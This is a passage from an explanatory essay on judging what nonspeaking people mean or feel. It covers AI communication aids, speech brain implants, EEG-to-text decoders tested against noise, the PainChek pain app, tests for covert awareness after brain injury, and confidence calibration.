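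The comparison with facilitated communication is fair for an aid that replies without any input from the user. Like a facilitator, the model or the person who wrote the profile supplies the message, and the listener credits it to the user. The comparison is much weaker for abbreviation expansion, where the user supplies every initial and can reject the result. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish a user who understands a message and chooses it from one who doesn't know what the device is saying on their behalf, and they don't claim that every aid with a language model would become "techno-FC". Their case rests on analogy and simulated chats, which show how an aid could go wrong but not how often this happens. Disconnecting the user's controls, the test already suggested for AI helpers, would show whether a particular aid goes wrong in this way.

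Griffiths and colleagues are particularly concerned about children who are still learning language through an aid. An adult who has lost the ability to speak usually knows what they want to say, but a child may still be working that out. Griffiths and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a therapist uses a photograph to ask a child about a past event. The child selects "nervous", then "me", then "Mom", and the therapist writes the words on a large sheet of paper. If a model had expanded "nervous" into a polished sentence, the therapist could not have told how much of it the child could express, and the child would have had less practice. Nobody has shown that this slows children's learning, and hearing fuller sentences might help some of them.

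### Speech implants

Speech implants also use language models, but they start from a much richer signal. The man with ALS has 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which of the 39 sounds of American English he is attempting. Language models then find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, and the text appears on a screen. A synthetic voice modelled on his own can read it aloud.

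Researchers usually measure accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. The table combines figures from Card and colleagues with others collected in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field.

| Participant | Year | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who lost speech after a brain-stem stroke | 2021 | 50 words | 25.6% |
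| Woman with ALS | 2023 | 50 words | 9.1% |
| The same woman | 2023 | 125,000 words | 23.8% |
| Bilingual user, in Spanish and English | 2024 | 178 words | 25.0% |
| Man with ALS | 2024 | 125,000 words | 2.5% |
| The same man | 2026 | 125,000 words | 0.8% |
| Locked-in person on a ventilator | 2026 | 50 words | 22% |
| The same person | 2026 | Unrestricted | 48% in the best block |

The best results all come from one man, who could still make sounds and move his face when he tried to speak. The locked-in participant, who had long been unable to speak, needed an implant at least as much but got far less accurate text from it.

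Language models account for a good part of this accuracy. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, reports that the 2023 system got 19.7% of speech sounds wrong before its language model was applied. If those errors were independent, a four-sound word would come out intact only about 42% of the time, yet the final text had about 76% of words right. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) built a decoder with no external language model for recordings from a participant with ALS. It got 23.80% of characters wrong, and most of its errors came from misplacing the breaks between words.

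Although these messages are produced with heavy use of a language model, accuracy tests indicate that their content comes from the participant. As in a message-passing test, the decoder isn't given the answer. The participant tries to say a sentence shown on a screen, and the decoder receives only his brain signals. A language model alone could not predict 99% of the words in sentences it had not seen, so nearly all of the information that identifies those words must come from the man's brain.

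### What the user's confirmation adds

Outside these tests, only the user knows the correct sentence. The man with ALS used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. He could correct each sentence and then rate it by looking at a button or moving a cursor. He rated 53.3% of the sentences as completely correct at once and corrected another 12.9%. He left 26.1% as mostly correct, which for him meant at least about two thirds of the words were right. The remaining 8% or so were incorrect.

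He rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct". It is grammatical and specific, and a listener could not tell which words were wrong. Without his rating, it might have been recorded as something he had said.

Card and colleagues could not check the participant's ratings independently, though he told them he pressed the wrong button on fewer than 1% of sentences. His confirmation is still much better evidence than a parent's confirmation that a baby was hungry, because he knows what he tried to say and the parent is guessing. The buttons also don't depend on the language model that wrote the sentence. The software retrains itself on sentences he has confirmed, so its training labels come from the person who was trying to communicate.

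Confirmation takes effort, however, and about a third of his sentences remained imperfect. The transcript should include his ratings, because a doctor who reads it later can't ask him about an odd phrase the way a relative reading the screen with him can.

Other teams are moving from scripted sentences to free conversation. Paradromics (2026), a company that makes a fully implanted device, announced that its first user had answered open-ended questions in her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone. NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026) describes an implant that decodes attempted gestures along with speech and displays both through an avatar. If the avatar's gestures come from the user's attempts to move, they are better evidence of that person's mood than an exclamation mark chosen by a language model.

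### Messages the user did not mean to send

A decoder can also produce words when the user isn't trying to communicate. In *Don’t put words in my mouth*, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) studied five people who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for epilepsy treatment. The participants spoke or mouthed the syllables "do, re, mi, fa, so, la, ti", and in another task watched and heard a woman say them. The researchers trained a decoder only on the participants' own speech and rest, then tested it while the participants listened. It sometimes classified what they heard as syllables they were producing.

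An implant that decodes speech the user only hears could attribute a visitor's words to the patient. Schippers and colleagues warn that carers who see too many false messages may start to disregard the device and miss real ones. The team also found that a classifier could distinguish listening from speaking and rest with high accuracy, so developers can train decoders to ignore heard speech.

Inner speech, the voice many people hear in their heads, raises a similar problem. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that imagined words produce a weaker version of the brain activity that accompanies attempted speech. Three participants with severe speech impairments imagined saying sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, which the researchers decoded with word error rates of 14% to 33%. With a 125,000-word vocabulary,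 the rates for two participants ranged from 26% to 54%. The participants preferred imagining speech because it took less physical effort than trying to speak.

The researchers then tested whether a decoder could pick up inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. An ordinary language model might have turned weak signals into "one, two, three" because those words often appear in that order, so Kunz and colleagues used a model that contained only numbers and treated each one independently of its neighbours. The decoded numbers still tended to rise as the participants counted, so the rise must have come from the brain signals.

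Free thought was much harder to decode. When participants thought about a favourite film quotation, for example, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the text was "largely gibberish with occasional plausible phrases". Kunz and colleagues declined to publish the sentences because they couldn't tell whether these represented what the participants had been thinking. That was sensible, since readers would probably have remembered the plausible phrases and taken them for thoughts.

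The team also tested two ways to keep inner speech private. They trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recorded data without making attempted speech harder to decode. For people who want to communicate by inner speech, they built a system that starts decoding only after the user imagines a keyword. In tests with one participant, it correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75% of the time. The keyword shows that the user wants to say something, but the user still has to check the decoded sentence.

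### Decoders that write from noise

Implants require brain surgery, so many researchers have tried to decode text from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. The signal is much weaker and less stable than an implant's. Researchers nevertheless reported encouraging scores for several EEG systems on ZuCo, a set of recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles.

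Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, checked those scores by replacing the EEG with random numbers. They trained and tested each model on all four combinations of EEG and noise. Training and testing on noise shows what score a model can reach without brain data. Training on EEG and testing on noise shows whether the trained model uses its EEG input. The table gives the results for a system built on BART, a language model. BLEU-1 scores are roughly the percentage of output words that also appear in the correct sentence.

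| Trained on | Tested on | Score with teacher forcing | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

The system did no better with brain data than with noise. The higher scores came from teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words each time it predicts the next one. This is a normal way to train a language model, but a patient's device would not have the correct words. Using teacher forcing in a test is like testing a patient with a facilitator who already knows the answer.

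When the model wrote on its own, the reading material hardly affected its output. For a review that called a film neither particularly good nor monstrous, the EEG version wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The noise version wrote that he had studied at the University of Virginia. Both sentences are fluent and describe an invented man. In a clinic, a model trained on patients' messages could just as easily write "I am comfortable" from noise.

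T5, one of the three language models that Jo and colleagues tested, scored about half a point to one point higher with EEG than with noise when it wrote alone. In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with eight models, including T5, and found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise on ZuCo. They blame the dataset, because EEG changes from day to day and ZuCo has no recordings of the same person reading the same sentence on several occasions.

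To address this, the team made a new dataset, COFETT, over eight days per participant. Participants read each sentence word by word and then silently recalled it, doing this 4 or 16 times per sentence. The models had to approximate the numbers that a language model uses to represent the sentence, rather than generate text. The average correlation was between 9% and 17% when the models used EEG and between 1% and 7% when they used noise, which the team takes as evidence that EEG contains decodable language.

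That evidence needs checking, because each of the eight models has a published noise score on COFETT that matches its noise score on ZuCo to two decimal places. Since the two datasets contain different sentences, the noise test may not have been run separately on COFETT. Because sentences were repeated, a model could also have recognised a sentence from its training, which is easier than decoding a new one. Zhang and colleagues found that the sentence a person was recalling had only a small effect on the EEG compared with differences between people and days.

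Later studies have included stricter controls, with mixed results. *EEGHyena2* (2026) compares its decoder with a language model given the same opening words of each sentence but no EEG. The decoder did better on some measures and worse on others. After the opening words, every method recovered fewer than 3% of the meaningful words in the correct sentence, and the language model without EEG recovered slightly more than the decoder.

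*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that the EEG contributed real information to the decoded sentences. Its system extracts a few key words from the EEG, and a language model then builds a sentence around them. Key words from the EEG gave better sentences than random words did. This comparison is useful, but a decoder could beat random words by favouring words that are common in the dataset. Running the whole system on EEG from a different sentence would rule that out.

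The same control would help interpret another recent result. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) shows that an earlier model writes fluent sentences when given pure noise, while the paper's own decoder produces no coherent text. The paper presents this as a good sign, and it does show that the decoder responds to its input. But random noise looks very different from EEG, so a decoder could learn to produce no coherent text from noise and still generate sentences that a real EEG recording doesn't support.

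### Measuring how much a translator uses its input

Research on sign language offers a way to make this kind of check for each word. Sign languages are full languages with known translations, so researchers can tell when a system has invented something. The usual scores compare the output text with a reference translation and ignore the video. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues, 2025) tested six such scores on German weather forecasts. All six could distinguish hallucinated translations from others, but the scores based on language models penalised small inventions in fluent sentences only lightly. BLEU, which simply matches words, was too strict, and its scores fell by more than half when the team reworded translations without intending to change their meaning.

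Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing?*, measure how far each word depends on the video. They run the translator with the correct video, with no video, and with a video of something else, keeping the preceding words the same. One of their main measures is

margin = log P(word | correct video) − log P(word | no video or wrong video, whichever is higher)

Suppose a word has a probability of 60% with the correct video and 55% with the wrong one. The margin, which is the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, is only 0.09, so the model would probably have written the word whatever the person signed. If the probability falls to 2% with the wrong video, the margin is 3.4 and the word clearly depends on the video. Hamidullah and colleagues combine margins with measures of how much the model's internal state changes when they remove the video. They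 then score a sentence by the 10% of its words, or parts of words, that depend least on the video.

Sentences with lower scores contained more hallucinations. For translators trained without sign-by-sign labels, the correlation was −0.68 on a Chinese dataset and −0.59 on a German one (−1 would be a perfect match). The paper also reports up to 97% accuracy at detecting hallucinated sentences. This is less impressive than it looks, because a single unsupported word counted as a hallucination and nearly all the sentences in the Chinese dataset seem to have contained one. Measures of the model's uncertainty sometimes did about as well as the video-based score, and combining the two worked best.

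The researchers also forced the translation models to begin with the wrong words. Given the German for "from the", a model trained without sign-by-sign labels continued with rain or snow easing in the Alps from the afternoon, regardless of what the person had signed. A model trained with those labels soon recovered from the wrong opening and described a low over the North Sea bringing snow, which was closer to the correct forecast.

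A translator can rely on a video and still misunderstand it, so a high margin doesn't show that the interpretation is correct. A low margin is still a useful warning, and developers of communication aids could calculate one without knowing what the user meant. In the example of the woman spelling by gaze, "tired" had a probability of 91% without her look at the second letter and 77% with it. The margin is −0.17, which is negative because her look made the word less likely. An aid that checked for negative margins could show her both sentences before speaking either one.

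## Pain and awareness: inferring a state from the face, body or brain

Carers and doctors sometimes have to judge a person's state without being told, as when a woman with advanced dementia winces while a nurse turns her in bed. Some AI systems now help by scoring pain from a person's face, and others by looking for signs of awareness in people who seem unresponsive after a brain injury. A mistake can leave pain untreated or influence a decision to withdraw life support.

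### How an app scores pain

PainChek is an Australian app for people with dementia who can't reliably say whether they are in pain. In *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System*, Atee, Hoti and Hughes (2018) presented it as an alternative to pain scales that clinics underuse. A carer points a phone or tablet at the person's face for three seconds while software checks for nine movements from the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible movement of the facial muscles. For example, unit 4 is a lowered brow and unit 43 is closed eyes.

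Each movement the software finds adds one point. The carer then completes a checklist of 33 other signs, covering the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. The app calculates a total score out of 42, according to *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*. A score of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild, 12 to 15 moderate, and 16 or more severe.

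The carer has far more influence on the result than the AI does. If the AI detects all nine facial movements but the carer ticks nothing, the result is only "mild", whereas the carer's ticks alone can produce a "severe" result.

The app is widely used. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* draws on 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Nearly 15,000 staff made these assessments after two hours of training on the tool.

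A version for babies, PainChek Infant, uses the face alone. It checks for six movements: a lowered brow, a wrinkled nose, lip corners pulled down, a mouth stretched sideways, parted lips and closed eyes. *The Clinical Suitability of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Pain Assessment Tool* argues that the tool ensures objectivity because the result doesn't depend on how the user interprets the child's expression. Software may well be more consistent than tired parents or nurses, but people chose which six movements count as pain, and a hungry or frightened baby may make some of the same ones.

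### What agreement with an observer proves

Researchers have mostly tested PainChek against other scales that an observer fills in. Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, studied 103 residents of US nursing homes with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. One rater used PainChek and another used the Abbey Pain Scale, which is common in Australia. Neither knew the other's scores. The two raters agreed in 92.7% of cases for "no pain", 69.1% for "mild", 75% for "moderate" and 83.3% for "severe". Two of the study's five authors work for PainChek.

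Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021) collected 302 pairs of assessments from only 22 people in a UK care home for *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*. All 22 had a painful condition, so the study provides little evidence about how often the PainChek app indicates pain in people who have none. In the general hospital study, one rater filled in PainChek and two other scales for the same patient. Agreement among those three scores could simply reflect that rater's overall impression, although a second rater also used PainChek independently.

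These studies tested the app in new countries and a new kind of ward, which matters because face-reading software can fail on people unlike those it learned from. But agreement with a trained observer shows only that the app can reproduce the observer's opinion. Parkinson's disease, for instance, can leave a face almost still, so the observer and the app could agree because both missed the patient's pain.

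*Pain in Children* warns that premature or very ill babies may not show the usual responses to pain because they lack the energy. A pain-detection tool for newborns therefore needs separate testing on premature babies. It also needs testing at hospitals that supplied none of its training images.

Agreement on PainChek's total score is also weak evidence about the AI, since the rater supplies 33 of the 42 points. Researchers could report the nine facial points separately and compare them with something other than an observer's opinion. For example, they could give some patients a painkiller and others a placebo, and see whose scores fell. Several studies compared scores at rest and after movement, which helps somewhat because moving a bad hip hurts, but effort also changes a person's face.

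Surgery gives a good reason to expect pain that doesn't depend on reading the baby's face, as vaccination does in studies of babies' cries. In *Parental Assessment of Postsurgical Pain in Infants at Home*, parents in Kosovo assessed their baby sons for up to three days after circumcision, using either PainChek Infant or an observer's scale. They made an assessment when they suspected pain, and again 30 and 60 minutes after trying to relieve it. A falling score would be consistent with pain relief, but a baby's face may also relax because he has been fed or has fallen asleep.

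### Do faces show feelings reliably?

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that faces reveal six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance predicts. But people also show anger in other ways, scowl when only concentrating, and express the same emotion differently in different cultures and situations.

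Each of these findings suggests a way for a pain score to go wrong. If some people don't grimace when they hurt, the software will miss their pain. If people grimace from effort or confusion, it will report pain that isn't there. Its error rates may also change when clinicians use it with a new group of patients.

Supporters of the "basic emotion" view reply that each emotion has a typical expression, which people vary or suppress to suit the occasion. Evidence for a link has also grown since the review. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding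 to detailed scenarios, and found that they portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency.

These results are compatible, because a pattern can be clear across tens of thousands of videos and still be a poor guide to what one person feels at one moment, which is what a carer needs to know. Neither side claims a fixed match between face and feeling. Barrett and colleagues quote Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, two leading supporters of the basic emotion view, who deny that there is a "one-to-one correspondence".

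Pain was not among the six emotions, and its expression may be more consistent than anger's. The dispute is a good reason to ask how often people in pain keep a still face, but it doesn't show that pain scores fail. At present, PainChek's facial scan is much better evidence that a face shows movements associated with pain than that the person is in moderate pain.

### "Imagine playing tennis"

After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but show no sign of awareness. Doctors used to call this the vegetative state, and many now call it unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. These patients may grimace or cry. Many clinicians consider this a reflex, according to *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026), but a pain app would count the same grimace towards its score. Watching the face more closely can't settle whether the grimace is a reflex or a sign of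 pain.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months, using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes how they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each task activated distinct regions of her brain, and the patterns resembled those of healthy volunteers.

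Clinicians now call it cognitive motor dissociation when a patient's brain responds to commands but the body doesn't. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* explains that testers compare the changes in a patient's scan during each task with those in healthy people's scans. Other teams do something similar at the bedside with EEG.

Brain activity in response to a command is better evidence than a grimace, because the tester chooses the command and so knows what response to look for. The patient also has to keep up the task for minutes, so a reflex is an unlikely explanation. But *From detection to decision* cautions that task-related activity can appear even in people who haven't fully understood the instructions. A clear positive result supports the claim that the patient followed a command, but it doesn't show what the patient feels.

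### One in four, and the patients who failed

The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), covered six centres in several countries. Of 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on MRI, EEG or both.

About half of those 60 already showed some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Hawkins applies the one-in-four figure to patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, but the study's percentages imply about one in five (28 of 140) for patients doctors had classed as comatose or vegetative.

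Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside. Only 43 of them passed the brain test, so it missed the other 69 (62%). Among healthy volunteers, 70% to 100% passed, depending on the method.

The rate of cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The centres recruited different kinds of patients and used different tasks and analyses, which could explain much of that range. MRI and EEG results also agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Patients' awareness can fluctuate between tests, and the two methods may measure different abilities, but with this much disagreement, at least some of the results are probably wrong.

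### Three patients and a statistical assumption

Damian Cruse and colleagues reported in 2011 that EEG had detected awareness in three of 16 patients in a vegetative state. They asked the patients to imagine moving a hand or their toes, in blocks of repeated trials, and trained a classifier to tell the two tasks apart. If the classifier did this more accurately than expected by chance, they concluded that the patient was following the commands.

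Cruse's team shared its data and software with a group of critics, Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, who argued in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (2013) that the statistics treated every trial as separate evidence, although neighbouring trials resembled one another. If a patient's jaw is tense during one block and relaxed during the next, the classifier can learn to recognise the tension, which contaminates EEG, and get a whole run of trials right without detecting any imagined movement. A cry classifier makes a similar mistake when it recognises the room instead of the baby's need.

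Goldfine and colleagues repeated the analysis, this time shuffling the "hand" and "toe" labels of entire blocks and checking how often the shuffled labels did as well as the real ones. Healthy volunteers still passed, but only one patient did, with a p-value of 0.0286. That was the lowest value possible with four blocks of each task, apparently because eight blocks can be divided into two groups of four in only 35 ways (1/35 = 0.0286).

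Testing 16 patients at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.8 false positives on average if none were aware. After Goldfine and colleagues corrected for this, no patient passed. They also compared brain rhythms during the task with those at rest, and the patients showed none of the changes they saw in healthy people.

The critics were right that the original statistics could not support the conclusion, but they did not show that the three patients were unaware, and they avoided calling the results negative. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) reported further evidence from a man whom doctors had repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years. This time they asked him to try to move his hands, with rests in between.

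### Testing patients who heard no command

*Covert Consciousness* proposed a "ghost response check", which would measure false positives by running these analyses on people who had not been asked to do anything. This resembles testing a brain-to-text decoder on noise, except that the input is real EEG.

In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) tested ten published methods on ordinary clinical recordings from 974 patients. No commands had been given, but the researchers marked where they would have been. Seven methods gave positive results in no more than 6.9% of patients. The other three gave them much more often, and did so again in a second group of 730 patients and in people who were comatose after cardiac arrest.

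| Method | First group | Second group | Coma after cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine's 2011 test, which compares brain rhythms during a task and at rest | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| A 2026 machine-learning method that searches many classifier settings | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| A 2018 test that looks for a response to touches the patient should count | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

Goldfine's own test had a version of the flaw that he and his colleagues found in Cruse's, because it treated related measurements within a command as independent. Correcting this reduced its false positives to 0.8% in the second group, and it still detected 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients really were imagining movements. The flaw doesn't undermine the 2013 reanalysis, because a tendency to produce false positives is unlikely to explain why it found nothing. Cruse's 2011 method gave a positive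 result for about 2% of the patients who had heard no command. That rate is fairly low, but it doesn't make the three original cases reliable, because their recordings contained unusually variable muscle activity.

The 2026 method searches for the settings and the moment at which its classifier scores best, and a wide enough search will find a good score by luck. When Gorenshtein and colleagues also required the classifier to score better than it did with shuffled labels, the rate of positive results in the first group fell from 22.2% to 2.3%. The method's developers intended a positive result only as a reason to begin training a patient on a brain-computer interface.

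Repeating a test further increases the risk of a false positive. Gorenshtein and colleagues ran the 2018 method on seven separate stretches of each patient's recording. They found a response in 14.1% of patients after one run and in 62.9% after all seven. Doctors have good reason to test more than once, because patients' alertness varies, but they then need a stricter threshold for a positive result.

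The study by Gorenshtein and colleagues shows that a method's name and stated error rate are not enough to judge a positive result, but it doesn't show that a fifth of reported cases are false. They rebuilt most of the methods from published descriptions, and a second version of two of them gave quite different results. A patient who hears a command but can't follow it may also differ from one who hears nothing.

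Other evidence suggests that positive results can help predict recovery. Hawkins cites a study in which unresponsive patients who tested positive were more than four times as likely as those who didn't to be functionally independent a year later. This could be because they were aware, or because their brains were less damaged in general.

### Movements too small to see

*SeeMe*, a system from Stony Brook University in New York, looks for responses in the face instead of the brain. It tracks individual pores on video, at a resolution of about 0.2 millimetres, while the patient hears recorded commands to open their eyes, smile or stick out their tongue. Cheng, Swarna and colleagues (2025) report in *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* that SeeMe detected eye movements after the command in 30 of 36 comatose patients, while doctors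 saw eye-opening in 25. SeeMe detected the movements an average of 4.1 days earlier than doctors did.

Opening the eyes is weak evidence of awareness, though, because a voice can rouse someone who doesn't understand the words, and patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome also open their eyes. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to identify from the movement which of the three commands the patient had heard. It was right 81% of the time for "open your eyes", 47% for "show me a smile" and 37% for "stick out your tongue". Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

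The 81% may also overstate how specific the movements were. The paper describes a random split of the data but doesn't say whether each patient's trials were kept together. Breathing tubes often hid the mouth, so 36 patients had usable videos for the eye command but only 17 for the mouth commands. A classifier could have relied on differences between those groups of patients instead of the movements.

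Chance movements could also produce false positives. *SeeMe* counts a video as positive if the patient moves after at least three of ten commands. If a patient twitched by chance after 10% of commands, 7% of videos would be positive. Over seven videos, roughly the average number of usable eye videos per patient, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40%. The real twitch rate may be much lower, and researchers could measure it by playing the patient unrelated sentences. Of five patients in whom only *SeeMe* found a response, three regained consciousness before leaving hospital, which is encouraging, although many patients recover anyway.

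### What a positive result is worth

The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common awareness is among the patients tested. For example, a test might detect 75% of aware patients and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. In a group of 2,000 unresponsive patients, 500 of them aware, it would give 375 correct positives and 75 false ones, so 83% of its positive results would be correct. If only 100 of the 2,000 were aware, it would give 75 correct positives and 95 false ones, and only 44% would be correct.

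In general, if *b* is the share of patients who are aware, *s* the share of those whom the test detects, and *f* its false-positive rate, then

P(aware | positive) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table adds two less favourable cases. One uses the 38% detection rate that Bodien and colleagues found in responsive patients, and the other uses the 23% false-positive rate of Goldfine's uncorrected test.

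| Patients who are aware | Aware patients detected | False-positive rate | Chance that a patient who tests positive is aware | Chance that a patient who tests negative is aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 75% | 5% | 83% | 8% |
| 1 in 20 | 75% | 5% | 44% | 1% |
| 1 in 4 | 38% | 5% | 72% | 18% |
| 1 in 4 | 75% | 23% | 52% | 10% |

Bodien and colleagues' 25% is the share of unresponsive patients who tested positive, and the true share who are aware is unknown. If the tests detected 38% of the patients who could follow commands and had a 5% false-positive rate, about 60% of the unresponsive patients could follow commands. With a 20% false-positive rate, about 27% could. The researchers designed their analyses to avoid false positives, which favours the higher estimate. But some centres compared EEG rhythms, as Goldfine's test does, and patients counted as positive if either their MRI or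 their EEG result was positive.

### Why a negative result does not show absence

Hawkins describes a woman who failed a brain-scan test, later recovered, and told researchers she had understood the task and tried to do it. A patient can also fail because of deafness, damage to the language areas of the brain, sedatives, tiredness or a noisy recording. The tasks require memory and sustained attention. In *An ethical framework to assess covert consciousness*, Young, Koch and Claassen (2025) call the current tests insensitive.

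Someone might feel pain or fear without being able to follow an instruction, so even a test that detected every patient able to follow commands could miss others who have these feelings. Newborns can't follow instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" either. In 1994 a task force of several medical societies nevertheless stated that patients in a persistent vegetative state were "unaware and insensate" and could not be conscious of pain. Failure to respond could not establish that these patients lacked awareness or felt no pain.

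Hawkins argues that doctors should presume unresponsive patients are conscious, whatever the scan shows, and should strongly consider treating them for pain. She accepts that painkillers and sedatives can make patients less alert and interfere with rehabilitation, so doctors have to keep reviewing the decision. This policy is reasonable under uncertainty and doesn't require anyone to claim that a particular patient is aware. A nurse can explain what she is about to do before turning a patient, and treat likely pain, while still writing "no response detected; awareness unknown" in the notes.

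## Measuring confidence and deciding when to abstain

Most interpreter models output a label, often with a percentage, and have no option equivalent to a nurse writing "awareness unknown" in a patient's notes. The percentage is useful only if it matches how often the label is right, and even then someone has to decide how high it must be before they act on the label.

### Three measures on ten cries

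Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the output is right. For every confidence level *p*,

P(output is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

If an app gives "hungry, 70%" for ten cries, about seven of those babies should be hungry. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system departs from this. A tester sorts the outputs into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

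ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of outputs in bin b and *N* is the total. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared gap for each output, where *o* is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose three apps name the cause of the same ten cries, and each gets six right.

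| App | Confidence it gives | Right answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% on five cries, 60% on five | 3 of 5, 3 of 5 | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| Same figure every time | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Informative | 80% on five cries, 40% on five | 4 of 5, 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.20 |

The overconfident app is 30 points too high on half the cries, which gives an ECE of 0.15. The app that always gives 60% has a perfect ECE, but it doesn't help a parent tell which answers to trust. Only the Brier score rewards the informative app for separating its better answers from its worse ones. A real test needs far more than ten cries, because an app that is right 60% of the time would get exactly six out of ten right only a quarter of the time.

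Developers often reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling. They divide all the model's scores by a number *T* before applying softmax, choosing the value that best fits labelled data kept out of training. With *T* = 2, the door slam that an app classed as "anxious, 62%" would become "anxious, 43%". The leading label stays the same, so the method can make a wrong answer less confident but can't correct it.

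### Calibrated to the label, not the baby

To compute any of these measures, a tester has to know which outputs were right, and in practice an output counts as right if it matches the label. Suppose parents write "hungry" whenever the last feed was more than three hours ago. If an app outputs "hungry, 80%" for a group of cries and parents wrote "hungry" for 80% of them, the app is perfectly calibrated. But its percentage reflects how often parents write "hungry", which may be far from the share of those babies who were hungry.

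*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) used 6,902 Italian clips in which speakers acted one of seven emotions and five listeners each said which one they heard. Individual listeners named the acted emotion 66.4% of the time. The most common of the five votes matched it for 79.1% of clips, ranging from 67% for fear to 92% for neutral speech. A model calibrated to the actors' instructions would therefore be miscalibrated to the listeners' labels, and neither label records what the actor felt. Cry datasets usually have only listeners' labels, because babies aren't told which emotion to express.

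### The ceiling that wrong labels set

Suppose every cry has one of three causes and the labels name the right one 75% of the time. A model that always knew the true cause would disagree with every wrong label, so it would score 75%. If a model is right about the cause with probability *a*, its expected score is

score = 0.75*a* + 0.25 × (1 − *a*)/2 = 0.125 + 0.625*a*

The second term covers cries for which the model and the label give the same wrong cause. The formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to the sound and to the model's errors, and that they are split evenly between the two wrong causes.

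The 75% label accuracy is also an assumption. In the French home study, Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues found that parents' explanations matched the action that stopped the crying 75% of the time, but nobody knows how often either matched the cause. If 75% of the labels were right, the study's 36% score would mean that the classifier identified the correct cause 38% of the time. Random errors in the test labels therefore can't be making a good classifier look bad, although errors in the training labels could have made it worse.

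A claimed accuracy of 95% on such labels needs another explanation. Luck could explain it in a test of 20 cries, where even a perfect model would match at least 19 labels about 2% of the time, but not in a test of hundreds. More than 75% of the labels may be correct. The same baby's cries may be in both the training and the test data. Or the labeling errors may follow a pattern that the model can learn, as in this invented set of 100 cries.

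| Actual cause | Cries | Parents' label | Perfect model | Model that learned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 60 | Hunger | Hunger | Hunger |
| Loneliness | 20 | Hunger | Loneliness | Hunger |
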